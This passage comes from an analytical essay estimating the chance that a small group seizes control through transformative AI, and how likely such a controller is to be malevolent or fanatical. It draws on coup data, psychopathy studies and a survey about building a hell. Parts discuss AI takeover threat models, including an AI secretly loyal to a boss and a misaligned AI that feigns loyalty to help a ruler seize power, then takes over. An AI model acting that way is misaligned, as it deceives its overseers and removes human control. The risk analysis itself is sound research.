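In some places, only a few people would already have to agree to a seizure of control. When the AI company Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that public shareholders would have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost every other matter, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control once the holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

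Spreading authority between founders and trustees makes it harder for any one person to take over the company. But voting rules determine who may appoint directors, and the danger Davidson describes comes from anyone who can secretly give the AI instructions. Davidson sees few effective checks on chief executives in practice and expects many of them to use AI to increase their own influence at least a little. A Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts (2026) found a similar worry, that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

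Hacking is one of the capabilities that Forethought worries about, and access to advanced hacking ability has already been exclusive for a time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In June the research group Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though how much it had improved at finding them was less clear. By then Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

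For about two months, one private company decided who could use an unusually powerful tool. It gave defenders access first, which lowers the risk, but a less scrupulous company could have chosen different users.

Governments can overrule AI companies. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models for all foreign nationals, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A state with this power can stop a company from taking over, but it can also reserve the best AI for itself, and then the risk lies with whoever runs the state. The chance of a takeover also depends on whether armed forces deploy AI soldiers to replace human ones. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours.

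These facts make it more likely that a few people will have the means to seize power. They give little evidence that any of those people would do it, so they justify only a modest increase in P(c).

### If the AI doesn't obey

An AI with its own goals might take over before any human can. Alexander puts the probability that the first unstoppable AIs will want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent. If such AIs always succeeded, the chance of human control would fall by a fifth.

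Fear of such an AI might also deter people, as Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Davidson. Company leaders who build a secretly loyal AI have just learned that AIs can hide their loyalties, so they should wonder whether theirs is really loyal to them. Even if they are 95 percent sure, they are taking a 5 percent chance of losing a very comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company already selling the AI has accepted that risk, and that training it to be loyal to the boss adds little to it. Filan answered that a coup would also mean spreading the AI faster and further than the company otherwise would. Davidson had not thought of this and agreed that it offers some hope.

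The deterrent will work best on cautious people, so those who go ahead anyway will tend to be less cautious. It will also be weak if people have good reason to trust their AI, and Davidson thinks the most likely outcome is that alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

Finally, a ruler might gain control and later lose it. Davidson describes a misaligned AI that pretends to be loyal, helps a power-hungry human into office, encourages the new ruler to put AI in charge of the army, and later takes over. If the AI has taken over by the twenty-year mark, this outcome counts as AI takeover.

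An example with invented numbers shows how the discounts combine. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that somebody would try to seize control if they were sure the AI would obey them. If fear of the AI deters a quarter of these attempts, the chance of an attempt falls to 15 percent. If half of the remaining attempts fail, the chance of a successful seizure is 7.5 percent. If one in five successful rulers then loses control to the AI within twenty years, P(c) is 6 percent.

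Not all of these discounts apply to Davidson's 10 percent, because his second step, that the plan works, already accounts for the chance that the AI is secretly misaligned. His estimate leaves out only the chance that the ruler later loses control. If one ruler in five does, the estimate falls from 10 percent to 8 percent.

### From one country to the world

Sole control means that no rival can check the controller. Someone who ruled the US unopposed would still have China as a rival. Davidson thinks the best route to ruling the world might be to take over the US first, because it leads in AI and is already very strong.

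To argue how the US could then dominate everyone else, Davidson compares it with the British Empire, a comparison suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman. The empire led the Industrial Revolution, and its share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The US already has about 25 percent. Its share can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's could, from one third to eight thirds, which would give it a 73 percent share. The first country to collect most of the sun's energy in space could raise that ratio much further without taking anything from anyone on Earth.

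The comparison is suggestive, but the empire's rise took four centuries and other countries copied its machines. 80,000 Hours says that a country trying to outgrow all the others would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. The US doesn't meet the first condition. Few experts on world affairs expect a single country to dominate soon. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, a 2026 survey, 7 percent of respondents predicted that the US would be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4 percent predicted China. About nine in ten expected the two to still be competing.

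A coup would make domination more likely. Davidson doubts that a democratic US would take everything for itself, because American companies compete to sell AI abroad and many Americans value their allies. A dictator could stop the sales and ignore the allies.

The estimate should treat China separately because a small leadership already governs it. The question there is whether AI would end that leadership's dependence on officers, officials and workers. Davidson considers this worryingly likely in countries that are already autocratic. The table below gives estimates of who will be in control twenty years after transformative AI arrives, assuming that it does.

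| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people gain full control of the US and its AI | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| They still have it after twenty years | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| The US then dominates every other power | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Sole control through the US** | **0.03%** | **1.6%** | **14%** |
| A few people gain full control of China and its AI | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| They still have it after twenty years | 50% | 80% | 90% |
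| China then dominates every other power | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| **Sole control through China** | **0.1%** | **2%** | **11%** |

The figures in the first line have some support. The low one comes from the coup record, the middle one from Davidson, and the high one from applying Davidson's two steps to both routes. The other inputs are guesses. Adding the estimates for the two countries puts P(c) for sole control between 3 and 4 percent, with extremes of about 0.1 and 24 percent. The extremes require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so 1 to 10 percent is a more sensible working range.

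The middle column also gives the chance that a few people control a great power without dominating the others. For the US it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 6 percent, and for China it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 38 percent. These cases need separate lines in the estimate, with a smaller share of the world's resources (s). Because the table counts only cases where control survives for twenty years, the chance that it lasts (d) should cover only the time after that.

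## The chance that the controller is malevolent or fanatical

Only a few percent of people have very strong dark traits, but the controller of transformative AI won't be a random person. P(m given c), the probability that whoever gains control has a particular motive, depends on how common the motive is among people in a position to seize power and on how much it helps them do so. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the EA Forum, recommends estimating these two factors in turn when too little is known about the individuals. When enough is known, it is better to assess the person directly. Current rulers have public records that can be studied, but nobody knows who will be in office when transformative AI arrives.

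### The calculation

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who are well placed to seize power, such as generals, ministers and the heads of AI companies, 20 are highly malevolent. Each of the 20 is ten times as likely as any of the other 980 to try for power and succeed. If one person in the group takes power, the chance that this person is highly malevolent is (20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 980), or about 17 percent.

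This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that the person won. If p is the malevolent share of the pool and r is how many times likelier a malevolent person is to win, then

P(malevolent given control) = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

If p is 0.02 and r is 10, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98), or about 0.17. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result changes with different ones.

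| Malevolent share of the pool | 3 times as likely to win | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

The ratio r combines how likely people are, relative to others, to try to gain power and to succeed if they try. People who are five times as likely as others to try and twice as likely to succeed have a ratio of 10. The ratio must also account for how likely they are to keep power, because P(c) in the previous section includes only controllers who still have it after twenty years.

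### How common strong dark traits are

Psychologists have studied psychopathy more than any other malevolent trait. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples of 11,497 adults from seven Western countries and estimated that 4.5 percent had psychopathy. Rates in single samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

Much of that spread comes from how researchers define a psychopath. Studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a trained rater scores an interview and the person's files, or its shorter version, gave a prevalence of 1.2 percent. Other methods, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4 percent. The checklist was designed for prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a ruthless executive with a clean record could easily score below the cutoff. Three of the questionnaire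 studies have a different flaw, because they counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the norm as a psychopath. On a bell-shaped scale, about 2 percent of the norm group will always score that high, however kind or cruel the group is.

Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is depend just as much on the diagnostic criteria. Among 43,093 American adults, 6.2 percent had at least five of the nine symptoms, at least one of which caused trouble at work or in their social life. When other researchers required every symptom to cause distress or impairment, the rate in the same survey fell to 1 percent. *What is malevolence?* points out that narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble may be more dangerous than those whose symptoms do.

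Sadism matters most for deliberate suffering, but the evidence on it is thinner. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) cites a rate of about 7 percent in student samples for mild, everyday sadism. In a much larger dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Many of them were probably thinking of someone who had wronged them, so this doesn't show that one person in six is a potential torturer. A stricter test is whether people give dark answers throughout the questionnaire. About 3 percent of those who take the same questionnaire online average at least 4 out of 5, although they chose to take it and may not be typical.

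Sadism questionnaires predict some of the cruelty seen in experiments where volunteers can blast an opponent with noise or feed bugs into a grinder that only appears to kill them. But Lobbestael and colleagues caution that high scorers don't always act sadistically.

Adding the rates for the separate traits would be a mistake, because they largely describe the same people. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* reports a correlation of 0.71 between psychopathy and sadism, and of at least 0.28 between any two of the four dark traits. In *The Dark Tetrad*, Gómez-Leal, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,149 adults into five groups by their profiles, and one group was high on the dark traits as a whole.

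Tests probably miss the malevolent people who matter most for this estimate. Althaus and Baumann argue that clever malevolent people with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist, are seldom convicted of crimes, and can lie on questionnaires. According to the review *Psychopathy and Sadism*, coldness and grandiosity predict sadism better than impulsive, antisocial behaviour does, so a cold and careful sadist might get only a moderate total score for psychopathy. Even people who live with someone don't reliably notice these traits. In a study of 259 couples that *What is malevolence?* describes, women tended to underrate their partners' psychopathy, and their ratings were least accurate for manipulativeness.

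A reasonable estimate is that 2 percent of people have dark traits strong enough to worry about, and anything from 1 to 5 percent is defensible. Psychopathy is more than twice as common in men as in women (7.9 against 2.9 percent), and most generals and heads of state are men, which is a reason to favor the upper half of that range.

### How much likelier malevolent people are to win

Nobody has measured r, but psychopathy data allow a quick but questionable estimate. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9 percent in samples from companies and other organisations, compared with 1.9 percent in the wider community. Dividing the odds in the first group (0.129 / 0.871) by the odds in the second (0.019 / 0.981) gives a ratio of 7.6, not far from 10.

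The 12.9 percent comes from three studies with a total of 668 people, many of whom had little power. In one study, at an advertising agency, nearly half the participants were low-level employees. The same calculation gives a ratio of 4.6 for university students, whose rate is 8.1 percent, even though universities don't select for callousness. Much of the gap between companies and the community probably comes from how each study recruited its participants and where it set the cut-off.

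Politicians are closer to the people in question. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a short dark-trait questionnaire with a five-point scale. A modest difference in averages can mean a large difference at the extreme. If we assume that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 15 percent of candidates exceed a cut-off that only 2 percent of students exceed, and r is around 8. But students are a poor stand-in for the public, and standing for a state parliament is very different from plotting a coup.

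Other evidence points to a lower ratio. In a study of 1,526 German adults, the admiration-seeking side of narcissism only weakly predicted who would be supervising other people two years later. Psychopaths with poor impulse control often end up in prison or homeless. In another study, corporate managers with psychopathic traits communicated well and thought strategically, but they managed people badly and their subordinates rated them poorly.

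Seizing a state is quite different from getting promoted, though. *What is malevolence?* cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan's argument that revolutions favour ambitious, ruthless people who don't mind risk. Fear that the AI will disobey also favours such people, because it deters cautious plotters most. A ratio of 3 therefore seems low for a violent or secret seizure, but it might be right for someone who wins an election and acquires obedient AI later.

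Historians could narrow the range by scoring the leaders of the 245 successful coups since 1950 for dark traits, using only what people knew about them before they took power. This would probably be more informative than another survey of students. If 10 percent of the leaders were highly malevolent, compared with 2 percent of the pool, r would be about 5, and if half were, it would be 49.

The ratio r has to match the pool. If an estimator starts from the 12.9 percent rate in organisations and keeps r at 10, the chance of a malevolent controller rises from 17 to 60 percent. But if part of that 10 reflects how ruthless people become executives, the estimator has counted their climb twice. China's leaders raise the same problem, because they have already won office. For them, r should describe the climb through the Communist Party and include nothing extra for a coup, since they don't need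 one.

### Counting fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. It uses support for ideological violence as its main proxy for fanaticism, on the grounds that people who approve of violence for a cause are usually sure of the cause and hate its targets. The total combines estimates for four groups.

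| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | A 2008–09 survey in 19 African countries on violence against civilians in defence of Christianity, and American surveys on religion in public life |
| Radical Islamists | About 400 million | A 2013 survey in 39 countries, in which answers representing 350 million Muslims favoured death for leaving Islam |
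| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Hardly any usable surveys |
| Revolutionary communists and far left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5 to 25 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers |

The groups add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, but the final range is lower because some people belong to more than one group.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of survey question. About 150 million Muslims thought suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, less than half the number who favoured death for leaving the faith. The American evidence includes some 50 million adults who agree that God has called Christians to rule over all areas of society, a statement that doesn't mention violence. Most of the surveys are ten to twenty years old. Althaus and co-authors checked their total against Gallup data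 from 2008 to 2010, in which about 760 million adults thought it sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. The match offers limited reassurance, because both figures count everyone who says such things to an interviewer as a fanatic. Some may have been thinking of a resistance movement fighting an occupier, and some real fanatics will have hidden their views.

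Even a perfect count would not be enough to estimate p, because it would include a huge number of people with no route to power. For example, it would include a farmer who tells a pollster that apostates should die but has no way to take over an AI company.

Governments are more relevant to count. Althaus and co-authors find only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its GDP. By these figures, fanatics rule a much smaller share of humanity than they make up, which implies an r of between about 0.15 and 0.3. If fanaticism greatly helped people win control of states, we would expect them to rule a larger share.

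That result is too neat, because the two counts use different standards. A person can be counted as a fanatic for one alarming answer, while a government is counted only if it is fanatical beyond reasonable dispute. The list of governments also depends heavily on the decision to leave out China. Althaus and co-authors, who say they are not experts on these countries, regard its government as authoritarian but pragmatic. Counting it as fanatical would raise the list's share of world GDP from half a percent to nearly a fifth.

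### Whether fanatics are likelier to win power

Fanatics may be more likely than others to gain control, partly because they are more willing to use violence. They see compromise as betrayal and will use terror where others hold back, which also makes their threats more credible. They have followers who will die for the cause, and they are prepared to let their people starve to fund the military. North Korea, for example, probably spends around a quarter of its GDP on its military and nuclear programme.

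The worst malevolent or fanatical regimes have been hard to remove from within, and it took foreign armies to bring down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

Althaus and co-authors add that most fanatics who came to power did so through violent coups or revolutions, and cite Lenin, Mao and the Iranian Revolution. This is evidence about how fanatical rulers rose, but estimating P(m given c) requires the share of successful seizures that fanatics led. The Chinese and Iranian cases were also mass movements from outside the state, which Powell and Thyne's coup data exclude. Those movements depended on millions of supporters. If obedient AI can replace soldiers and clerks, a large and devoted following matters less than it used to.

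Fanatics also have serious handicaps:

- **Poor judgement.** Mao's Great Leap Forward caused one of the deadliest famines in history. The Islamic State spent men and money holding Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there.
- **Few allies.** Communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists tend to hate each other, and they despise moderates too. Hitler and Stalin's pact lasted less than two years.
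- **A weak starting position.** Liberal democracies have about 75 percent of world GDP, and the leading AI companies are American. Althaus and co-authors think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI.

Bad judgement handicaps a fanatical regime less than one might expect. The Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, because a regime can let its engineers think freely about engineering while demanding ideological conformity from everyone else. It can also steal technology it can't invent, and a stolen AI model might give better advice than the regime's own officials. A weak starting position is harder to overcome and makes conquest by one of today's fanatical states unlikely, so a fanatical controller would more plausibly come from inside a leading country or company.

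Fanatics tend to announce their views, which makes them easier to spot inside a company than many malevolent people. Hitler set out his racial theories and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power. A company's security staff could hardly miss an engineer who published something similar, but a charming sadist might work there unnoticed for years.

But the number of fanatics can change quickly. Fewer than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust. A fair guess is that 1 percent of the people now placed to control advanced AI are fanatics and that fanaticism makes them three times as likely to win control, which gives a 3 percent chance that the controller is a fanatic. Both inputs are less certain than the ones for malevolence. If fanatics were no more likely than others to win, the chance would be 1 percent, and if they were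 ten times as likely, it would be 9 percent.

### If AI makes a seizure bloodless

AI might also change who tries to seize power. Althaus and co-authors suggest that it could allow coups that rely on clever manipulation and involve little bloodshed. People who would never order troops to fire on a crowd might then attempt one, so malevolent people and fanatics might be only somewhat more likely than others to do so.

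If so, r would fall, but the danger might not. The table compares the two kinds of seizure for a pool of 10,000 people, using made-up chances that each person tries to seize control.

| | Violent seizure | Bloodless seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each of 200 malevolent people tries | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that each of 9,800 others tries | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected attempts by malevolent people | 2 | 4 |
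| Expected attempts by others | 9.8 | 98 |
| **Malevolent share of attempts** | **17%** | **4%** |

Malevolent people's share of attempts falls by about three quarters, but they make twice as many attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds in both cases, the chance of a malevolent controller rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, while the chance of any seizure rises from about 1 to 10 percent. An estimator who lowered P(m given c) but kept a P(c) based on old-fashioned coups would wrongly conclude that the danger had shrunk.

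A wider pool of people who could seize power makes the world safer only if less cruel people take power first and shut the others out. If the chance that anyone seizes power is 10 percent, that can't happen often.

It is also doubtful that AI would tempt decent people more than cruel ones. People known for killing their allies have trouble finding accomplices, and obedient machines would remove that obstacle. In the table, AI makes the others ten times as likely to try. If it did the same for malevolent people, they would make twenty attempts and their share would stay at 17 percent. So Althaus and co-authors are probably right that bloodless methods would attract less cruel plotters, but this is at least as much a reason to raise P(c) as to lower P(m given c).

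### People who are both

Dark traits and fanaticism need separate evidence. A historian who cites a leader's hateful speeches as evidence of both fanaticism and malevolence counts the same evidence twice.

Malevolence and fanaticism overlap, however. Dark traits correlate with support for extremist ideologies. Althaus and co-authors say that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits, while many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

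The lottery counts leaders who are both malevolent and fanatical only once if it uses the four separate categories of motive. In the example below, 2 percent of the pool is malevolent, 1 percent is fanatical, and 0.3 percent is both.

| | People per 1,000 | Tickets each | Total tickets | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent only | 17 | 10 | 170 | 14% |
| Fanatical only | 7 | 3 | 21 | 2% |
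| Both | 3 | 15 | 45 | 4% |
| Neither | 973 | 1 | 973 | 80% |

The chance that the controller is malevolent, fanatical or both is just under 20 percent. Adding the chance of malevolence (18 percent) to the chance of fanaticism (5 percent) would give 23 percent, because leaders who are both would be counted twice. The error is small here, but it grows with the overlap. If every fanatical leader were also malevolent, the correct total would be 18 percent.

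People in the "both" row get 15 tickets each. Multiplying the two ratios would have given them 30, but that assumes the advantages are independent. Malevolence and fanaticism can each make a person willing to kill rivals, and someone with both traits gains that advantage only once.

The "fanatical only" row may deserve a higher probability than history suggests. Leading a mass movement seems to take vanity and ruthlessness, which movement leaders usually have. But a sincere believer with a senior job at the right AI company might not need a movement if the AI obeys whoever controls it.

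The 80 percent in the last row aren't all harmless either, because some will be retributivists. A survey by Althaus and co-authors suggests that more than a tiny fringe of people want evil people to be punished forever.

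## Whether a cruel controller would cause suffering on a vast scale

A controller might want people to suffer but do little about it, or might run torture camps for thirty years and then stop. In the formula, *a* is the chance that a controller acts on such a motive on a large scale, and *d* is the chance that the resulting system lasts. The evidence on *a* consists of one survey about eternal punishment, some history, and a lot of argument about what rulers would want if they could have anything.

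### The survey on eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,084 respondents, after excluding those who failed an attention check, admitted to less than complete honesty, gave an impossible age or contradicted themselves. The survey asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a little later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers treated the two answers as contradictory if they added up to more than 110 percent.

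Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. In paraphrase:

- If there is no hell, we should make one, so that all evil people suffer extremely and forever.
- The world should have a system that inflicts endless, unbearable pain on those who deserve it.
- I would create such a system if I could.

Survey respondents also chose how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with options from "not at all" to "forever". Althaus and co-authors count someone as "consistent and concerning" if they rated a statement at least 5 out of 7, chose "forever", and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this fate.

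| Consistent and concerning on | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Making a hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Having such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Creating it personally | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the respondents thought that at least 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7 percent or more.

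Religion can't fully explain support for making a hell, because most people in both China and the UK are atheist or agnostic, according to the researchers. Sadism can't fully explain it either. Support had a correlation of 0.25 with scores on a sadism questionnaire, which was chosen because none of its items mention deserved suffering. The correlations with several fanaticism items ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in answers that each measure accounts for, which is about 6 percent for sadism and 14 percent for the strongest fanaticism item. Many people who want a hell are therefore neither especially sadistic nor especially fanatical.

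### How far to trust the answers

Survey answers about strange hypotheticals are known to be unreliable. Respondents on these websites earn more per hour if they hurry, and Althaus and co-authors suspect that many of them answered as if they had been asked whether they were for or against evil people. Others may like the idea of hell as a deterrent but hope that nobody ends up there.

Many answers were also inconsistent. In the Pakistani sample, 51 percent agreed that we should make a hell, but only 25 percent agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met the third condition as well. The three-part rule removes many careless answers, but people who answered some questions carelessly may not have meant their other answers either. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample remained after the earlier exclusions. If the six national samples were equally large, that is fewer than 70 people,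 and the 10.5 percent is about seven of them.

The gap between countries may partly reflect how respondents were recruited. The British and American respondents behind the lower raw figures came from the website Prolific, while the Chinese, Turkish, Saudi and Pakistani respondents came from another site, Positly. The two sites attract different people even within one country. Among Americans, 39 percent of the Prolific sample were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of the Positly sample. The Positly figure is much closer to those in representative surveys. Although professional translators worked on the questionnaire, words like "evil" and "deserve" may also have different connotations in different languages.

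The rates fell slightly when the researchers kept only the 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language, never contradicted themselves on the two shares and wrote thoughtful free-text answers. The answers are probably not all noise, but they are poor evidence for any exact percentage, so I would not build an estimate on the difference between 14 and 19 percent. A cautious estimator might assume that half of the Americans whose answers were consistent and concerning meant what they said, which gives about 6 percent.

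### From an answer to an act

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists he would never want to act on it. Many respondents probably also have such fantasies without wanting to act on them.

Torturing people is normally hard work, and the torturer has to face the victim. Althaus and co-authors point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove both obstacles. It could ask its controller what they want and then carry it out, so that acting would take the controller no more effort than filling in a survey. They compare this with the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, who probably could not have killed the city's people by hand.

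But a ruler who gives the order knows that somebody will suffer, however advanced the technology that carries it out, while survey respondents know that their answers will have no effect. A ruler who was horrified by the first results could also stop as easily as they had started, unless they never looked at the results or had made the order irreversible.

Most religious believers would object too. As far as Althaus and co-authors know, no serious theologian has ever proposed that humans should build a hell. Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God, so a man-made hell would be blasphemy, and many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone or that the damned cease to exist. This is reassuring about ordinary believers but not about the atheists who gave the same answers. Some fanatics also feel bound to make scripture come true, which is apparently part of why Yigal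 Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

A few people with power over prisoners have done more than talk. Althaus and co-authors cite a 2023 report in which a former Iranian official said that virgin prisoners were raped to keep them out of paradise. They also argue that torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison often went beyond what interrogation or deterrence required, which suggests that someone wanted the suffering itself. But that person may have been a guard rather than the ruler, and a ruler with obedient machines would have no human guards.

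### Whether the wish grows with resources

A controller who really wants to hurt people may want to hurt only a limited number of them. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a ruler who hates a man called Bob. The ruler could torture Bob and a thousand other enemies forever and still leave almost the whole universe alone. To cause harm on a cosmic scale, the ruler would have to create trillions of copies of Bob, which would take very unusual beliefs about what it means to harm someone.

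One commenter on the essay described the type of person who posts flashing images on a forum for people with epilepsy, and who might torture a trillion victims precisely because it would be the most evil thing anyone could do. Another expected a selfish dictator to terrorise a small circle and leave the other galaxies unused. The second outcome seems more likely for most sadists, since a person can only watch so many victims.

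Althaus and co-authors think fanatics are more dangerous here because moral goals tend to require more resources than selfish ones. An egoist might be satisfied with the resources of one or two galaxies, but someone who believes that every punished sinner makes the world better has no obvious reason to limit how many are punished.

Retributivists, however, want to punish people who have done wrong, and their view gives them no reason to create wrongdoers in order to punish them. A retributivist fanatic would be finished after punishing every guilty person alive, so there would be billions of victims at most. Many fanatics don't want their enemies to suffer for long. Nazi ideologues wanted Jews to disappear, and a regime that kills its victims causes far fewer person-years of agony than one that keeps them alive.

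The suffering could still last much longer. If a fanatic condemned 1 percent of today's population and kept them in agony for a million years, that would come to 80 trillion person-years, even with no new victims. Fanatical movements also tend to find new enemies. Althaus and co-authors describe "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, until anyone who proposes mere execution looks like a traitor. They call this possibility far-fetched, but the Cultural Revolution and the French Terror showed some of the same pattern.

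Fanatics probably want suffering on a larger scale than sadists do, though the difference is smaller than descriptions of moral goals as resource-hungry imply. The amount of suffering fanatics want grows with the number of people they consider guilty and how long they want to punish them, but not necessarily with the amount of energy they control.

### Whether it survives reflection

The CEV in the essay's title stands for coherent extrapolated volition, meaning a person's wishes after the kind of idealisation in Buhler's tree. The essayist believes that nearly all people, including dictators, would by this standard choose a world full of happy people. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people and likes some of the things everyone likes. He probably doesn't enjoy faking elections. In the comments, the essayist is more than 90 percent confident that Putin would not fill the universe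 with people to terrorise.

The essayist concedes that fanatics might be an exception but doubts that they can hold power, because competitive positions require a well-functioning mind. Hitler and Mao are major counterexamples. The essayist also expects people to give up desires based on false beliefs, so a man who wants hell because God ordained it will stop wanting it once he learns there is no God. A commenter replied that the man might still want hell, because it may have become part of his idea of a just world.

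Althaus and co-authors go further and doubt that fanatics would reflect at all. Someone who believes he has the word of God sees changing his mind as heresy and thinks that becoming a better person means becoming more devout. They imagine a theocrat in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and now has a superintelligent AI. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to tell him that his life's work was a string of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his feelings might prefer to rearrange the world to fit his beliefs. By contrast, many people with strong dark traits know what they are like and wish they were different, although some sadists are happy with themselves.

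An old reply to the worry about cruel controllers is that a terrorist group clever enough to build a superintelligence that obeyed it might also be wise enough to let the AI improve on its members' values. Althaus and co-authors trace this reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They answer that the group could steal the technology without having that wisdom.

The comparison matters less than the length of the debate suggests, because an intent-aligned AI does what its controller wants now, and a ruler can give orders without reflecting first. If Putin's wishes after ideal reflection are harmless, that helps only if he asks for the reflection before he does something permanent, and I suspect most rulers would never ask for it.

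### Whether it can be traded away

Suppose other people offer a sadist three extra galaxies in exchange for closing the torture chambers. Althaus and co-authors think most malevolent people would take the deal, since they are self-centred and opportunistic. Fanatics, who treat compromise as betrayal, probably wouldn't. Their goals may also be incompatible with anyone else's, as when one side's only demand is that the other not exist.

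Fanatics do sometimes bargain, as Hitler and Stalin did when they made their pact, and one who won't compromise on doctrine may still compromise on territory. But fanatics would probably be less willing to give up punishing people they consider wicked than sadists would be to give up cruelty they practice as a hobby.

A sadist might also accept a substitute for real victims. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggested that sadists value the feeling of power, which an AI could supply without victims, for instance with convincing puppets that feel nothing. The essayist objected that by this reasoning every wish is really a wish for a feeling, which few people would accept about their own wishes. Both have a point, because some sadists would settle for puppets while others would feel cheated. Puppets would not satisfy a fanatic who wants real sinners punished for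 real sins.

Trade would limit cruelty mainly in a divided world, because under sole control nobody else has any galaxies to offer. Substitutes would work whether control is sole or divided.

### Secure rulers and disobedient machines

Much of what dictators do is meant to keep them in power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that someone who already leads the world and has enormous wealth has less practical reason to mistreat anybody. Stalin needed terror partly because his colleagues could have removed him, and he might have executed fewer of them if they had posed no threat.

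This is a good reason to expect the typical secure dictator to be milder than history suggests. But it doesn't apply to people who enjoy cruelty or think it right, and security would also remove all their practical reasons for restraint. Davidson thinks humans who seize the world are more likely than an AI to hurt people out of sadism or revenge. On balance, he leans towards thinking a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human.

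He is optimistic about AI because companies train it to be helpful, harmless and honest, while evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness. He adds that future systems may get far more of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity but not kindness. If an AI's good character lasts, it might run a ruler's economy but refuse to run the torture chambers.

However, the ruler can change the AI. In the February 2026 essay *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace worries that an authoritarian who understands what AI can do will use the police and the army to take over the project. The Chinese government, for example, would obviously win a serious disagreement with the AI company DeepSeek. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US military over whether the company could forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and Tetraspace thought the other big American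 companies had given in.

Tetraspace also sees some hope, because alignment is a precise technical problem and a tyrant who fires people for bringing bad news will probably fail at it. But Stalin got his atomic bomb even though he backed the crank Lysenko over real geneticists. Decent engineers might volunteer to help such a tyrant, reasoning that if they refuse, someone incompetent will do the job and kill everyone.

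Refusal is therefore most likely to help if the AI's values are in place before the ruler takes power and are very hard to remove. Conversely, an AI could do more harm than anybody asked for. Althaus and co-authors speculate that an extremely sycophantic system might build its owner's paradise from scripture and also build a hell for the damned, because in some scriptures the saved can look down at them.

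### A rough value for a

The table turns these arguments into numbers for a sole controller. All the inputs are guesses, and each row assumes that the rows above it hold.

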